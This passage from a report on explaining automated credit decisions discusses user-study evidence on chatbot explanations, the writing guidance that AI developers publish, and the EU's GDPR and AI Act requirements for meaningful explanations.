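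The comparison with the chart-only group may overstate how much the chatbots helped. Before chatting, people in both chatbot groups read a page telling them to find out what the explanation could and could not show. The page suggested questions very similar to those in the test, such as whether improving the applicant's on-time payment rate would increase the score. The chart-only group never saw this page, so some of the improvement may come from the page rather than the chatbots.

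Both chatbot groups had the same hint, so the difference between them is better evidence. Adding another chart improved results by 16 points for feature importance and 26 for ICE. This supports the same team's earlier argument that disclaimers are not enough and that explanations work better in pairs. Pairs likely work better because seeing which chart answers a question makes it easier to remember which one doesn't.

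It is less certain that the system needs to explain a chart's limits at all. The online study had no group that received a second chart without being told what was wrong with the first, so the evidence that a second chart alone fails comes from the nine interviews. Participants in the online study were also tested within minutes of the conversation, and they didn't have to make a decision or find a mistake by the model. Even with the full system, they drew more than a third of the unsupported conclusions.

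Ratings would have been a poor guide to how well people understood the explanations. Among people given feature-importance charts, those who also learned about the charts' limits scored 21 points higher at recognising what the chart couldn't tell them than those who had only the chart, but they rated the explanation as less detailed. Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly between groups.

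### What developers ask of their assistants

Companies that build chatbots publish rules for how their models should write. In the 27 October version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asks for answers that are clear, concise and well organised, with bold type and lists used judiciously to help people scan. A direct answer should come first, followed by reasons where appropriate. Answers should be longer for complicated topics and shorter for simple factual questions.

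In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how many piano tuners work in Chicago. The preferred reply estimates about 100 and then gives the assumptions behind the estimate. OpenAI classifies the same estimate without an explanation as a violation. This fits the evidence well, because the assumptions give the reader something to check.

OpenAI's rules on length also fit the experimental results, though the reason OpenAI gives is that redundant text wastes users' time and developers' money. In the experiments, extra words made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell whether it was right.

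Helping people scan is a riskier aim, since the students who checked answers faster with highlights also accepted more wrong ones.

OpenAI wants a model to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" unless someone asks for numbers. First-person phrases like these did better than impersonal ones when Kim, Liao and colleagues compared them. But people can respond very differently to similar phrases, such as "pretty sure" and "quite sure", and they disagree about what percentages measure. The experiments don't show whether words or numbers are better. OpenAI's rule is a reasonable default as long as the model expresses doubt where doubt is warranted.

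The spec also tells models not to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and not to alter the facts to suit how a question is phrased. The second rule covers the applicants who ask leading questions about their debt and history. When there is a lot of detail, the model should summarise the main points and offer the rest on request. Like other expandable detail, this can leave a warning in the part that nobody requests.

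OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how models behave. The spec is a target, and according to its own text, the models people use don't yet fully meet it.

OpenAI updated the spec on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The Explanation Navigator does something similar with the question "How much will my estimate fall when I pay this off?", which assumes without support that the estimate will fall.

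The release notes also describe changes to the models. In March 2026 OpenAI reduced what it considered unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, and in May it made overly long or bullet-heavy answers less common in GPT-5.5 Instant. It attributes the March update directly to user feedback, but users may dislike helpful caveats as well as useless ones. First-person hedges, for example, made people more accurate but less willing to use the system again.

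Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives more general guidance. It says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should not create false impressions through selective emphasis, misleading implications or technically true statements. This comes closer than most guidance to addressing how an explanation can leave the reader with a wrong belief even when every statement in it is accurate. But it concerns attempts to mislead, and the person who drew the applicant's bar chart wasn't trying to mislead anyone, so developers also have to look for false impressions that nobody intended.

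### What European law requires

In the European Union, people subject to certain automated decisions have a legal right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what this means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check.

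The Court held that the person must receive a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

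The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, not just plausible. The letter citing the applicant's frequent job changes would fail because the lender's model has no employment data. The model's code would also fail, because she couldn't follow it. The SHAP chart is harder to classify because it is concise and reflects the model, but it doesn't show her what would have changed the result and could mislead her about it.

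The plain letter from earlier in the report gives her the main reasons without saying how far her data would have had to differ. If the ruling applied to this lender, a letter like this would probably serve her better:

> Our software used your debts, income and credit history to estimate a 62% chance that you would not repay. We refuse applications above 40%. We would have approved yours if you had owed half as much, or had the same debts but a twenty-year credit history. Paying off everything you owe would only have lowered the estimate to 44%, so we would still have refused.

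This explanation follows the Court's suggestion and answers the question the applicant is most likely to get wrong. But Tešić and Hahn found that people treat counterfactuals as advice about the world, so the lender should add that these figures describe this decision and don't guarantee the next one.

The EU's AI Act deals with different readers in separate articles. Article 13 requires the maker of a high-risk system, such as one that scores people's creditworthiness, to design it so that the companies using it can interpret its output, and to give them instructions they can understand. Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision based on such a system the right to ask the company that used it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

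The high-risk rules, including Article 13, were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The date for Article 86 is less clear because it is in a different chapter of the Act but covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk.

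Neither the ruling nor these articles require a lender to check whether anyone understood the explanation. A lender could check cheaply by showing a draft letter to a few dozen people and asking them whether paying off all the debt would have secured the loan. The possible answers would include "I can't tell from the letter".
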